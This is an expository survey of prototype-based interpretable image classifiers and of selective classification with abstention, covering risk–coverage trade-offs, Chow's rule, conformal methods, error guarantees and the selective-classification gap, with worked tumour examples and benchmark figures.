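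In one experiment, researchers added specially designed noise, too faint for a person to notice, to photographs the network had labelled correctly. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score, and still named the right species. The attack worked on at least 93% of the photographs sampled. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced the attack's success rate to about 30%, but also lowered the networks' accuracy by around 20 points.

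Noise like this does not occur by accident, so their other experiment is more relevant to ordinary use. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as could happen if a dataset combined pictures from two sources. They then trained three networks, which labelled 80% to 82% of the test photographs correctly when photographs of the same 100 species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when the test photographs were left unaltered. The networks had learned to rely on traces of compression that people barely see.

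The explanations did not reveal this. They matched one bird's head with another, which looked sensible. But the similarity dropped sharply when Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the compressed photograph with the original. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its malignant scans came from one machine. The prototype would look like a tumour, but part of the match might be due to the scanner.

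Compressing random training photographs from every species largely solved the accuracy problem, with 76% to 78% of the original photographs labelled correctly. The similarities still varied, but much less. Hoffmann and colleagues presented their results as a reason for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

In 2026, Janusz and colleagues still listed this instability among the most critical limitations of prototype networks, because a slight change to a picture can activate a different set of prototypes. They tested ProtoQuant on a benchmark for this problem. Their measure of how much prototype activations changed was 0.07 with a vision transformer and 6.80 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network. They think the transformer is steadier because it uses attention to share information between patches of the picture.

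But attention also makes it harder to say where a match came from. If the embedding of a bird's wing contains information about its head, a box around the wing does not show all the evidence. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured this leakage by giving transformer-based classifiers each explained region with the other patches removed. On the bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 points for the two least affected methods, by 40 for a ProtoPNet, by 48 for ProtoPFormer and by 82 for ProtoViT, which left it close to chance.

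Some of that loss could arise because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions, so Tomczyk and colleagues retrained the last layers on such regions. This recovered only part of the accuracy. They also painted over a part with the picture's average colour and measured how much evidence the classifier still attributed to it. Existing models still attributed 75% to 95% of the original evidence to the hidden part.

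Their alternative, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and computes an embedding for each from its own pixels. It also computes one for each of the 15 pairs of parts, because some evidence depends on how two parts go together. The class score is the exact sum of the contributions from these 21 embeddings. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part, the stated contributions predicted the effect with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ordering. No competing method exceeded 0.34. IsoPartFormer also had a higher average accuracy than the leaky prototype models across 11 datasets, although its main version uses a very large transformer, which probably helps. These results are good evidence that leakage is a fault of particular designs and that developers can avoid it.

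Even when all the evidence comes from inside the box, a person may not know which property produced the match. Two bird heads, for example, can share a colour, a shape or a texture. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, note that neural networks tend to rely on texture and colour, while people tend to rely on shape, so a person may well guess wrong. Earlier methods estimated how much each property mattered to a prototype, but Pach and colleagues object that "color is important" doesn't specify which colour.

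LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture before making a decision. One branch receives a greyscale version of the picture and detects shapes and textures. The other receives a shrunken colour version and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes. For each prototype, LucidPPN multiplies the two branches' scores at every location and keeps the highest product. If the head in a picture scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour, the product is 0.18, and the user can see that colour lowered the score.

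Randomly shifting the hues of the bird photographs cut PIP-Net's accuracy from 83.9% to 53.0% and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%, while LucidPPN's grey branch stayed at 80.3%. On car models, which come in many colours, adding the colour branch made no difference. Someone looking at PIP-Net's matching patches could not easily have told that the network relied so heavily on colour.

Pach and colleagues also asked 60 people to guess which of two species a network had chosen, using its prototypes but not its scores. The half who saw LucidPPN's explanations were right 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw PIP-Net's and 50% for random guessing. The difference was only just statistically significant. They acknowledge that their method cannot separate shape from texture or contrast. It would not have exposed the compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, because a grey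 picture keeps many of the traces that compression leaves.

### A prototype may not stand for one recognisable thing

A prototype need not be something a person could name, such as a wing or a beak, because nothing in the weighted sum requires it. *Personalized Interpretability* describes a PIP-Net prototype that responds to both throats and heads, in different colours, and proposes using user feedback to split such prototypes. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the training patches with generated pictures that strongly activate one feature of a classifier and as little else as possible. These pictures avoid the irrelevant background in a cropped photograph, but they are not past cases.

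Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise what a prototype stands for. Their method, DisParQ, learns 1,024 prototypes without labels from the embeddings of a frozen vision transformer. It selects at most 16 for each picture and assigns every location to exactly one of them. A separate code records how each part looks in that picture, so one wheel prototype can cover several kinds of wheel.

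The study compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, which builds on a network trained to match pictures with text. Each of the 120 participants answered 42 questions about prototypes from the three methods, without knowing which method each prototype came from. The pictures showed birds, cars and a wider range of objects from the PartImageNet collection. Every prototype was among the four most important for some prediction, and the study showed it to participants as a set of the patches that activated it most strongly.

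Half of the questions asked for a 1-to-5 rating of how consistently the patches showed the same visual feature. DisParQ's prototypes got significantly higher ratings overall than either competitor's. The advantage was largest for birds. For cars it was significant only against CFM, and for PartImageNet all three methods got similarly low ratings.

The other half tested whether participants could find the prototype in a new picture. They saw four marked regions and chose the one they thought matched, or "None of the above". The correct answer was the region where the model located the prototype. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, which would be at most 25% with random guessing.

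| Method | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 65 | 73 | 69 | 69 |
| PIP-Net | 64 | 64 | 53 | 60 |
| CFM | 50 | 57 | 49 | 52 |

All three methods did much better than chance, so their prototypes convey something. But even with DisParQ, participants were wrong roughly three times in ten, although they had seen each prototype's clearest examples.

The two tests also gave different results. Participants rated DisParQ's bird prototypes as clearly more consistent than PIP-Net's but were hardly any better at locating them. On PartImageNet, they rated the two about equally but located DisParQ's far more often. How well a set of patches seems to belong together is therefore a poor guide to whether a person knows what the model will match next. Developers who want to check their prototypes should ask people to locate them as well as rate them.

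A test without human participants points to similar limits. Pardyl and colleagues described a marked part of one picture by the prototypes it contained, then searched other pictures for the region with the most similar description. The top result was the same part 79.7% of the time on PartImageNet but only 36.8% of the time on the birds, where the labels distinguish 15 points on the body. DisParQ still did better than the other methods that learn without labels.

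DisParQ's prototypes are clearer, but its prediction is no longer a simple sum. A small transformer combines the selected prototypes into a new embedding, which a classifier then labels. To explain a label, the program removes one prototype at a time and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. For one photograph of a blue jay, the head and the wing accounted for 81% of the total fall. Removing prototypes this way measures a real effect on the score, but it can miss redundant evidence. If either the head or the wing were enough to identify the bird, removing only one might change the score very little.

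### What a reader can infer from a displayed case

In the tumour prediction worked by hand earlier, the ragged-edge prototype had a similarity of 3.9. A radiologist who sees it can conclude that the network found a close match to a patch from a real malignant tumour, and that the label depended on this match.

She cannot conclude that every scan with an equally strong match would be labelled malignant. Under Soria and colleagues' method, a guarantee would require three of the four prototypes in the table, including the even texture that counts towards "benign". She also cannot be sure that the ragged edge produced the match. A person chose that name after looking at the patch, and the network may have responded to the scanner's noise or to something outside the box. She could test this by covering the edge and running the network again. If the similarity hardly changes, something else produced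 the match.

The match also gives little indication of how likely the tumour is to be malignant. The past case has a confirmed diagnosis, but a similarity of 3.9 is not a malignancy rate, and one case cannot show how many similar tumours turned out to be benign.

A neighbour found after the decision shows only that the network gives the two scans similar embeddings, at least in the features the search compares.

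## How does abstaining trade coverage against error?

To abstain sensibly, a classifier needs only a confidence score that roughly ranks its predictions by how likely they are to be right, so that the labels it withholds would have been wrong more often than the labels it gives. The score doesn't have to give the actual probability that each label is right.

### Coverage and selective risk in formulas

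Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write a selective classifier as a pair of functions, f and g. The first is an ordinary classifier, which gives instance x the label f(x). The second, g(x), is 1 if the classifier gives that label and 0 if it abstains. Usually g compares a confidence score κ(x) with a threshold θ:

g(x) = 1 if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

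Let E stand for the average over all the instances the classifier might meet, y for the true label, and ℓ for a loss that is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Multiplying by g(x) removes the errors on instances where the classifier abstains, and dividing by coverage gives the error rate on the instances it labels. Developers estimate coverage and this error rate by counting on a test set.

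Suppose a classifier labels ten tumours. Sorted from most to least confident, its predictions are right (R) or wrong (W) in the order R R R R W R R W R W. The table shows what happens as the confidence threshold drops and the classifier abstains on fewer tumours.

| Labels given | Last label added | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | R | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | W | 1 | 50% | 20% |
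| 6 | R | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | R | 1 | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | W | 2 | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | R | 2 | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | W | 3 | 100% | 30% |

Selective risk is 30% at full coverage, 14% (1 in 7) at 70% coverage and zero at 40%. But lowering coverage from 70% to 50% raises the risk to 20%, because the classifier withholds two right labels and still gives a wrong one that scored higher. Abstaining on more instances reduces the risk only if the error rate on those instances is higher than the current selective risk. With thousands of instances the small jumps even out, but risk can still rise as coverage falls wherever the score ranks instances badly.

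The curve of error against coverage depends only on how the predictions are ordered by confidence, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) points out. Doubling all the scores in a two-class network makes every softmax probability more extreme but doesn't change the order of the predictions, so the curve stays the same. A network can therefore be badly overconfident and still make a good selective classifier. Researchers often summarize the whole curve in one number, but a hospital using the classifier has to choose a point on the curve.

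### Chow's rule

The best point depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Suppose a right label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and an abstention costs d. If the most likely class has probability p, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p, the chance that it is wrong. Abstaining costs d whatever the truth is. The classifier should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as

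p < 1 − d

This is Chow's rule with its threshold specified. If an error is ten times as bad as referring the patient to a specialist, d is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. If an error is only twice as bad, the threshold is 50%, and a classifier with two classes never abstains, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 50%.

The same costs determine which row of the table is best. When d is 0.1, labelling all ten tumours costs 3, labelling seven costs 1.3 (one error and three referrals), and labelling four costs only 0.6. When d is 0.4, labelling seven has the lowest cost at 2.2, compared with 2.4 for labelling four.

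Some errors can be worse than others. In the general form of the rule, set out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021), the classifier abstains when even its best label has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.1 and a referral 0.05. Calling a tumour benign has a lower expected loss than a referral only if the probability of malignancy is below 5%, and calling it malignant does only if that probability is above 50%. So the classifier refers a tumour that is 80% likely to be benign, but calls a tumour malignant when that is only 60% likely.

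Few hospitals could agree on such numbers. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine assigning a number to an autopilot handing the car back to its driver. A developer can avoid choosing these numbers by fixing a target for selective risk and looking for the highest coverage that meets it, or by fixing the coverage and looking for the lowest risk. For example, a bank with enough staff to check 200 of every 1,000 loan applications would set coverage at 80%.

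Franc and colleagues proved that if the true probabilities are known, all three problems have the same kind of solution. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected cost and abstains if that cost is above a threshold. If the cost equals the threshold, the classifier may have to decide at random whether to abstain. Only the threshold differs between the problems, so a developer with a good score can switch between costs, risk targets and coverage targets without starting again.

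A risk target limits only the average chance of error, so it can allow a higher chance of error for some patients, which might surprise them. Suppose half of all tumours carry a 1% chance of error and the other half 9%. Labelling all of them meets a 5% target exactly, so the best strategy under that target includes labelling the tumours with a 9% chance of error.

Chow's rule is sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, and the true ones are unknown. If a network is right only 80% of the time when its softmax probability is 0.9, a threshold of 90% accepts labels with a higher expected loss than referral. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on abstention, Rabanser (2025) recommends correcting the probabilities on held-out data before setting such a threshold. A coverage target is less sensitive to these errors because it depends only on how the cases rank by confidence.

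### Putting a threshold on a finished network

The easiest way to build a selective classifier is to keep a trained network unchanged and abstain whenever its top softmax probability falls below a threshold. Other scores can replace softmax, including some based on past cases. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv tried one called Monte Carlo dropout, which runs an image through the network many times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the output varies. On small images the two scores did about equally well. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout.

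Coverage depends on which data the developer uses to set the threshold. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) aimed for 75% coverage on CIFAR-10 by setting a softmax threshold on the training pictures, but got 64% on the test pictures, probably because the network gave higher confidence scores to pictures it had already seen. Setting the threshold on fresh pictures fixes this. These pictures don't need labels, because coverage doesn't depend on which predictions are right. With n fresh pictures, coverage is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 pictures and a probability of 95%, this margin is 4.3 percentage points.

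### Training the network to abstain

When the option to abstain is added only after training, the network has already learned to label every instance, including those on which it will later abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to studying for an exam in which students answer five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may well score higher than one who studies all ten. Their network, SelectiveNet, learns which instances to label at the same time as it learns how to label them.

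SelectiveNet has one body and three outputs. The first predicts the label. The second produces a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the confidence score. The third also predicts the label, but serves only during training. Training minimizes

L = α [r + λ · max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α) h

Here r is the selective risk on the training pictures, computed with a smooth loss instead of an error count, φ is the coverage, and c is the target coverage. If c is 80% and coverage falls to 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 with λ at 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used. Coverage above the target adds no penalty. The last term, h, is the third output's loss on all the pictures, and α was 0.5. Without h, the network would fit a convenient subset of the pictures before it had learned any useful features, and that subset would tend to be the wrong one.

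On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet mislabelled 0.86% of the pictures it answered, compared with 1.05% for softmax thresholding, or about 69 errors instead of 84 on 8,000 answered pictures. At 95% coverage, the error rates rose to 4.16% and 4.55%. SelectiveNet needed a separately trained network for each target coverage.

Later methods gave the network an extra class that means "abstain". No training picture belongs to this class, so the network has to learn from the loss when to use it. Deep Gamblers (2019) uses a loss with a fixed reward that sets how readily the network abstains. Self-adaptive training (2020) gradually blends each training label with the network's own predictions, and when the label and predictions keep differing, the loss pushes the network towards the extra class.

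The advantage of these methods has not held up well. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, where earlier comparisons had used at most ten datasets. Averaging the softmax probabilities of several separately trained networks always ranked first. Plain softmax thresholding had the next lowest average error. At each coverage level, 8 to 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best, but SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers each fell significantly behind that group at least once. On two-class problems at 70% coverage, softmax thresholding made about 36% as many errors as always guessing the more common class would have, and Deep Gamblers made about 56% as many.

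An improvement proposed in 2023 supports the same conclusion. It keeps a network trained by one of these methods but ignores its abstention output, and instead abstains when the softmax probability falls below a threshold. A developer with a working classifier would do well to start with a threshold, which takes almost no work to add and can be changed later without retraining.

Pugnana and colleagues also measured how abstaining affects the rarer class. They used seven two-class datasets in which that class made up at most a quarter of instances. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods cut the rarer class's share among the labelled instances to less than half its overall share. SelectiveNet cut it to about 38% of its overall share. If malignant tumours are the rare class, a classifier could reach a low selective risk largely by labelling benign ones. Two methods designed to protect the ranking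 between the classes, AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC, kept the rarer class's share almost unchanged.

### Choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee

None of this guarantees a particular error rate on new instances. The top four predictions in the table were all correct, but that could be luck.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method allows for luck. It takes a trained network, a confidence score, a target error rate, and a set of labelled instances that the network has not seen. For a candidate threshold, the program counts the n instances that pass it and the e errors among them. It then finds the error rate b that solves

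Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j from 0 to e

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j instances from n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true error rate is b. At any higher error rate, so good a result would have a probability below δ. The program can therefore treat b as an upper limit on the selective risk, and this limit fails with probability less than δ.

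If b is below the target, the program tries a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each try is another chance to meet the target by luck, so the program divides δ by the number of tries, which is 13 for 5,000 instances.

When there are no errors, the equation reduces to b = 1 − δ^(1/n), which shows how much data a guarantee needs. With δ at 5% and a single threshold fixed in advance, four correct answers out of four only limit the error rate to 53%. A hundred out of a hundred limit it to 3%, and a limit below 1% requires 299 answers, all correct.

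Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ set to 0.001 and used about 5,000 labelled images for the CIFAR datasets and 25,000 for ImageNet to set the thresholds.

| Dataset and network | Target error | Error on test pictures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
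| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

In the last row, a prediction counts as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. The error stayed below the target every time, but coverage was lower on harder tasks. These networks date from the mid-2010s, and coverage would be higher with a better network at the same target.

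When Pugnana and colleagues applied the method to 16 kinds of selective classifier, it worked well for lenient targets but often failed for strict ones. When the target was one tenth of the error from always guessing the most common class, the worst classifier's error averaged almost three times the target. This may not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the error stays below the limit b that the program reports. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that b can end up far from the target if the confidence score is poor, so anyone who uses the method should check b against the target.

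### Conformal abstention

Conformal prediction, which dates from the late 1990s, outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. For each possible label, the program measures how strange the instance would look among the past cases if that label were true, then computes the share of examples that look at least as strange. It keeps every label whose share is above a chosen level ε. In the strongest version, the set misses the true label with probability exactly ε.

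With two classes, the set can hold one label, both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues build a selective classifier that accepts only sets with one label. The other two outcomes distinguish the two kinds of abstention. A set with both labels means that the instance doesn't look strange enough under either label to rule that label out, as with tumour B, which lay between the classes. An empty set means that the instance looks strange under both labels, as tumour C might if the measure of strangeness took distance into account.

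It's tempting to read ε as the error rate of the labels given, but it isn't. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so all the other errors fall on the sets with one label:

selective risk = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one label

With ε at 5%, if 1% of the sets are empty and 70% have one label, the selective risk is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.70, or 5.7%. If none are empty and only 40% have one label, it is 12.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used several different formulas for this error rate, none of them quite correct for this setting. The formula above holds when the program learns the true label after every prediction and adds it to its past cases. A hospital that calibrates the program once and never updates it gets a weaker guarantee, with a second parameter for the chance that the calibration data were unlucky.

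With hundreds of classes, requiring a single label may rule out useful answers. A birdwatcher, for example, might prefer "one of these two warblers" to no answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which instances to accept and another to decide how many labels to list for them.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes conformal risk control, which keeps the expected loss below a target, averaged over all the calibration sets that a developer might have drawn. A hospital that drew a poor set could therefore stay above the target for as long as it kept the resulting threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee instead limits the chance of this to δ, usually by giving up some coverage.

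### When the guarantees lapse

Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that the labelled instances and the future ones are independent draws from the same distribution. The conformal methods need only exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the old and new instances is equally likely. A new scanner or a change in which patients the hospital sees breaks both assumptions. The threshold stays the same, but its error limit is no longer guaranteed. Retraining the network also voids the guarantee, because it changes the scores.

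Pugnana and colleagues tested an extreme case of unfamiliar input by showing their image classifiers pictures of random pixels. A good selective classifier would abstain on all of them, but none of the 16 they tested did so on every dataset. On a dataset of tissue images, most of the classifiers labelled nearly every random picture. The best method, which used disagreement between ten networks, still labelled 22% on average. A guarantee about selective risk covers only familiar instances, so it cannot replace the distance check that caught tumour C.

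Some guarantees don't require instances to come from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers a program that keeps adjusting as instances arrive, even if an adversary picks them, and gets only partial feedback on its answers. An older line of theory, surveyed in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015), requires a classifier to make no errors. Instead of a fixed distribution, it assumes that one rule in a known, finite list is always right. The classifier keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and answers only when they all agree. After each abstention, it learns the correct label, which eliminates at least one rule, so a list of a million rules leads to at most 999,999 abstentions.

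Allowing a single error cuts that limit to 2,000, and allowing two cuts it to 300. In general, with N rules and k allowed errors, the limit is (k + 1) · N^(1/(k+1)). These are worst cases, and no hospital has a list that certainly contains the perfect rule, but they show that almost all of the abstentions may go towards avoiding the first error or two.

### When the classifier is a language model

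A language model that picks one of several fixed answers is a classifier, so it can abstain by the same rule. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested this on small open models with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. One confidence score was the average log-probability of the words in an answer. Another came from having the same model check the answer.

| Model and measure | Average log-probability | Self-check |
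|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, error at 80% coverage | 36.9% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-7B, coverage at 10% error | 0.9% | 46.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B, error at 50% coverage | 46.2% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B, coverage at 10% error | 0.2% | 9.6% |

With error limited to 10%, Qwen-7B could answer almost none of the questions using the first score, but nearly half using the second, the self-check. The self-check did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, Qwen-7B's error there was 39.5% with the self-check and 37.5% with the total log-probability of the answer, so a developer has to test the score on the task at hand.

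Abstaining can raise the error rate on the remaining answers if the confidence score is poor. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, had six language models break biomedical questions into conditions, which a smaller model then compared with the abstract of a research paper. The answer was yes, no or maybe, and the confidence score was the largest gap between support and contradiction for any essential condition. Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers raised the error rate for all six models. For GPT-4o mini it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%, and for Flan-T5, the most accurate of the six, from 44.0% to 46.3%.

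Abdaljalil and colleagues nevertheless write that abstention reduced error substantially on both of their datasets. Their figures show that error fell from about 60% to about 50% on the other dataset, SciFact. However, a stripped-down version of their system that fell back on a noncommittal answer scored 100% there, which suggests that every claim they tested had the same correct label. The biomedical result is more informative. A possible explanation for it is that the score reflects only the clearest condition, while the answer can depend on several.

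Developers can also train a language model to say that it doesn't know. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that this typically fixes the model at one combination of coverage and risk, whereas adjusting a threshold can reach every point on the risk-coverage curve. A fair comparison sets the threshold to match the trained model's coverage, then compares the errors.

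The guarantees also carry over to large language models. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) is close to Geifman and El-Yaniv's. It uses labelled questions to compute an upper limit on the error at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that without this kind of calibration, even a score that ranks errors well does not guarantee any error rate. Its guarantees also assume exchangeable or independent data.

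*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) mixed unanswerable questions with ordinary ones and found that models were about as confident on the unanswerable questions as on ordinary questions they got wrong. Where a single confidence threshold could be certified, it had to be so strict that it guaranteed answers to only 12% to 31% of the questions the model would have got right. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the threshold could not be certified because it accepted too many unanswerable questions. The paper proposes adding a second threshold, on a score for whether the question can be answered, and choosing both thresholds on one set of questions and certifying them on another.

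## How close do selective classifiers come to the ideal, and how is that measured?

An ideal selective classifier gives every correct label before any wrong one. It makes the same mistakes as the classifier it is built on, but its confidence score puts them all last. If the classifier labels a share a of all instances correctly, the ideal accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a

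Seven of the ten labels in the previous section's table of tumours were right, so a is 70%. The ideal makes no errors up to 70% coverage. After that it can add only wrong labels, so its accuracy at 80% coverage is 70/80, or 87.5%.

| Coverage | Ideal accuracy | Actual accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| 60% | 100% | 83.3% | 16.7 |
| 70% | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3 |
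| 80% | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this difference the selective-classification gap. Here it averages 0.063, or 6.3 points, over the ten possible coverage levels.

Sometimes no confidence score could close the gap. Suppose the ten scans looked identical and 70% of tumours that look like this are malignant. The classifier's best choice would be to call all ten malignant. It would get seven right, and nothing in the scans would show which three were wrong.

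### What causes the gap

Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five causes and argue that it is at most their sum:

gap ≤ label noise + limited capacity + ranking error + sampling error + optimisation error and distribution shift

Label noise is the chance that even the best possible classifier would be wrong, averaged over the accepted instances. Ambiguous instances contribute to it, and the identical scans are an extreme case. Limited capacity covers mistakes that a better model would avoid, such as those made because the network is too small to learn the difference between two classes.

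Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong instances. Suppose a classifier has a 95%, 90%, 70% and 60% chance of being right about four tumours, respectively. At 50% coverage, it should label the first two, for an expected accuracy of 92.5%. If it labels the first and third instead because their confidence scores are highest, the expected accuracy is 82.5%, so the ranking error is 10 percentage points.

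Sampling error comes from measuring accuracy on a limited test set, and it halves when the test set is four times as large. The last cause combines imperfect training with any difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on, such as scans from a new machine.

The sum is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation because the causes overlap. A larger network often improves both its labels and their order, for example, so nobody can say what share of a gap comes from ranking error. The printed formula for limited capacity is also flawed. If "malignant" is coded as 1 and "benign" as 0, the formula gives the maximum penalty when the classifier correctly labels a certainly benign tumour as benign.

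### Better accuracy also shrinks the gap

In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, the average gap varied with the network's size and the data's difficulty. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.086 for a small convolutional network and 0.033 for the larger ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.004 on clean pictures to about 0.1 on pictures badly damaged by effects such as noise, blur and fog.

These figures depend on the classifier's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence score. With a random score, a classifier with accuracy a would have an average gap of −a ln a, which is 0.35 at 50% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A more accurate classifier can therefore have a smaller gap without being any better at ranking its correct predictions above its wrong ones.

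In Rabanser and Papernot's test of Gemma 3, a family of open language models from Google, the larger model seems to have had a smaller gap from the ideal because it answered more questions correctly. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 56.2% of the time and had an average gap of 0.114. The 12-billion-parameter model was right 68.9% of the time and had a gap of 0.091. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that more capacity reduces the gap. But random ordering would have given gaps of 0.324 and 0.257, so each model's gap was about 35% of the random one. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the shares were 35% and 37%, so the larger model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

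Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by how far people and language models agreed on the answers. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter with the most agreement and 0.316 on the quarter with the least. Random ordering gives an average gap of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so confidence was of little use on the quarter with the least agreement. They attribute the larger gap to label noise, but disagreement can also mean that a question is hard, and a better model might then get it right.

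### Calibration does not fix a bad order

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right, so that 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose the ten tumours' scores run from 99% down to 90% and average almost 95%, although only 70% of the labels are right. A developer could bring the average down to 70% by rescaling the scores to run from 85% to 55%, keeping the tumours in the same order. At 70% coverage, the classifier would still label the same seven tumours and make the same error.

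The curve of error against coverage depends only on the order of the predictions, so a correction that preserves the order cannot improve it. Such a correction can still help a hospital that uses Chow's rule, which needs real probabilities.

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores by one number, T, before softmax. This can change the order in which the classifier accepts instances, but only when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one instance has class scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. When T is 1, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the classifier accepts the first instance before the second. When T is 3, the probabilities are 0.411 and 0.428, so the order reverses. Such swaps depend on an unusual combination of scores, so they have little effect on the curve.

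The CIFAR-100 experiments compared temperature scaling with self-adaptive training, which changes how the network learns, and with averaging five separately trained networks. The last two methods reorder predictions more freely than temperature scaling does. The table uses figures from the version of the study in Rabanser's thesis. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

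| Network | Measure | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Five networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| Small network | Average gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-18 | Average gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
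| WideResNet-50 | Average gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed almost all the calibration error but hardly changed the gap. Averaging five networks cut the gap by about a quarter.

Researchers disagree about why averaging helps. Rabanser and Papernot credit the new order. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, cite work suggesting that such ensembles mainly improve the predictions. *Towards Better Selective Classification* similarly argues that networks trained to abstain do better because they are better classifiers, not because of their abstention mechanism. The gap shrinks as accuracy rises, so we can't tell from a smaller gap alone which explanation is right.

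Rabanser and Papernot also propose a test for whether a score's ranking of instances could be improved. A developer trains a second, small network to predict from an instance's embedding whether the first network's label is wrong. If it predicts errors better than the first network's confidence does, the embedding contains information that the score does not use. On CIFAR-10, the second network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it gained a lot over plain and temperature-scaled softmax, but little over the average of five networks.

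### When poor calibration is a warning

A score can be calibrated overall and still rank predictions badly. Suppose a classifier gives 90% confidence to 100 "malignant" labels and 100 "benign" ones, and 81 of the malignant labels and 99 of the benign ones are right. The score is perfectly calibrated, since 180 of the 200 labels are right, but the classifier should accept the benign labels first. *Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) is about predictions that have the same calibrated confidence but may still differ in their risk of being wrong.

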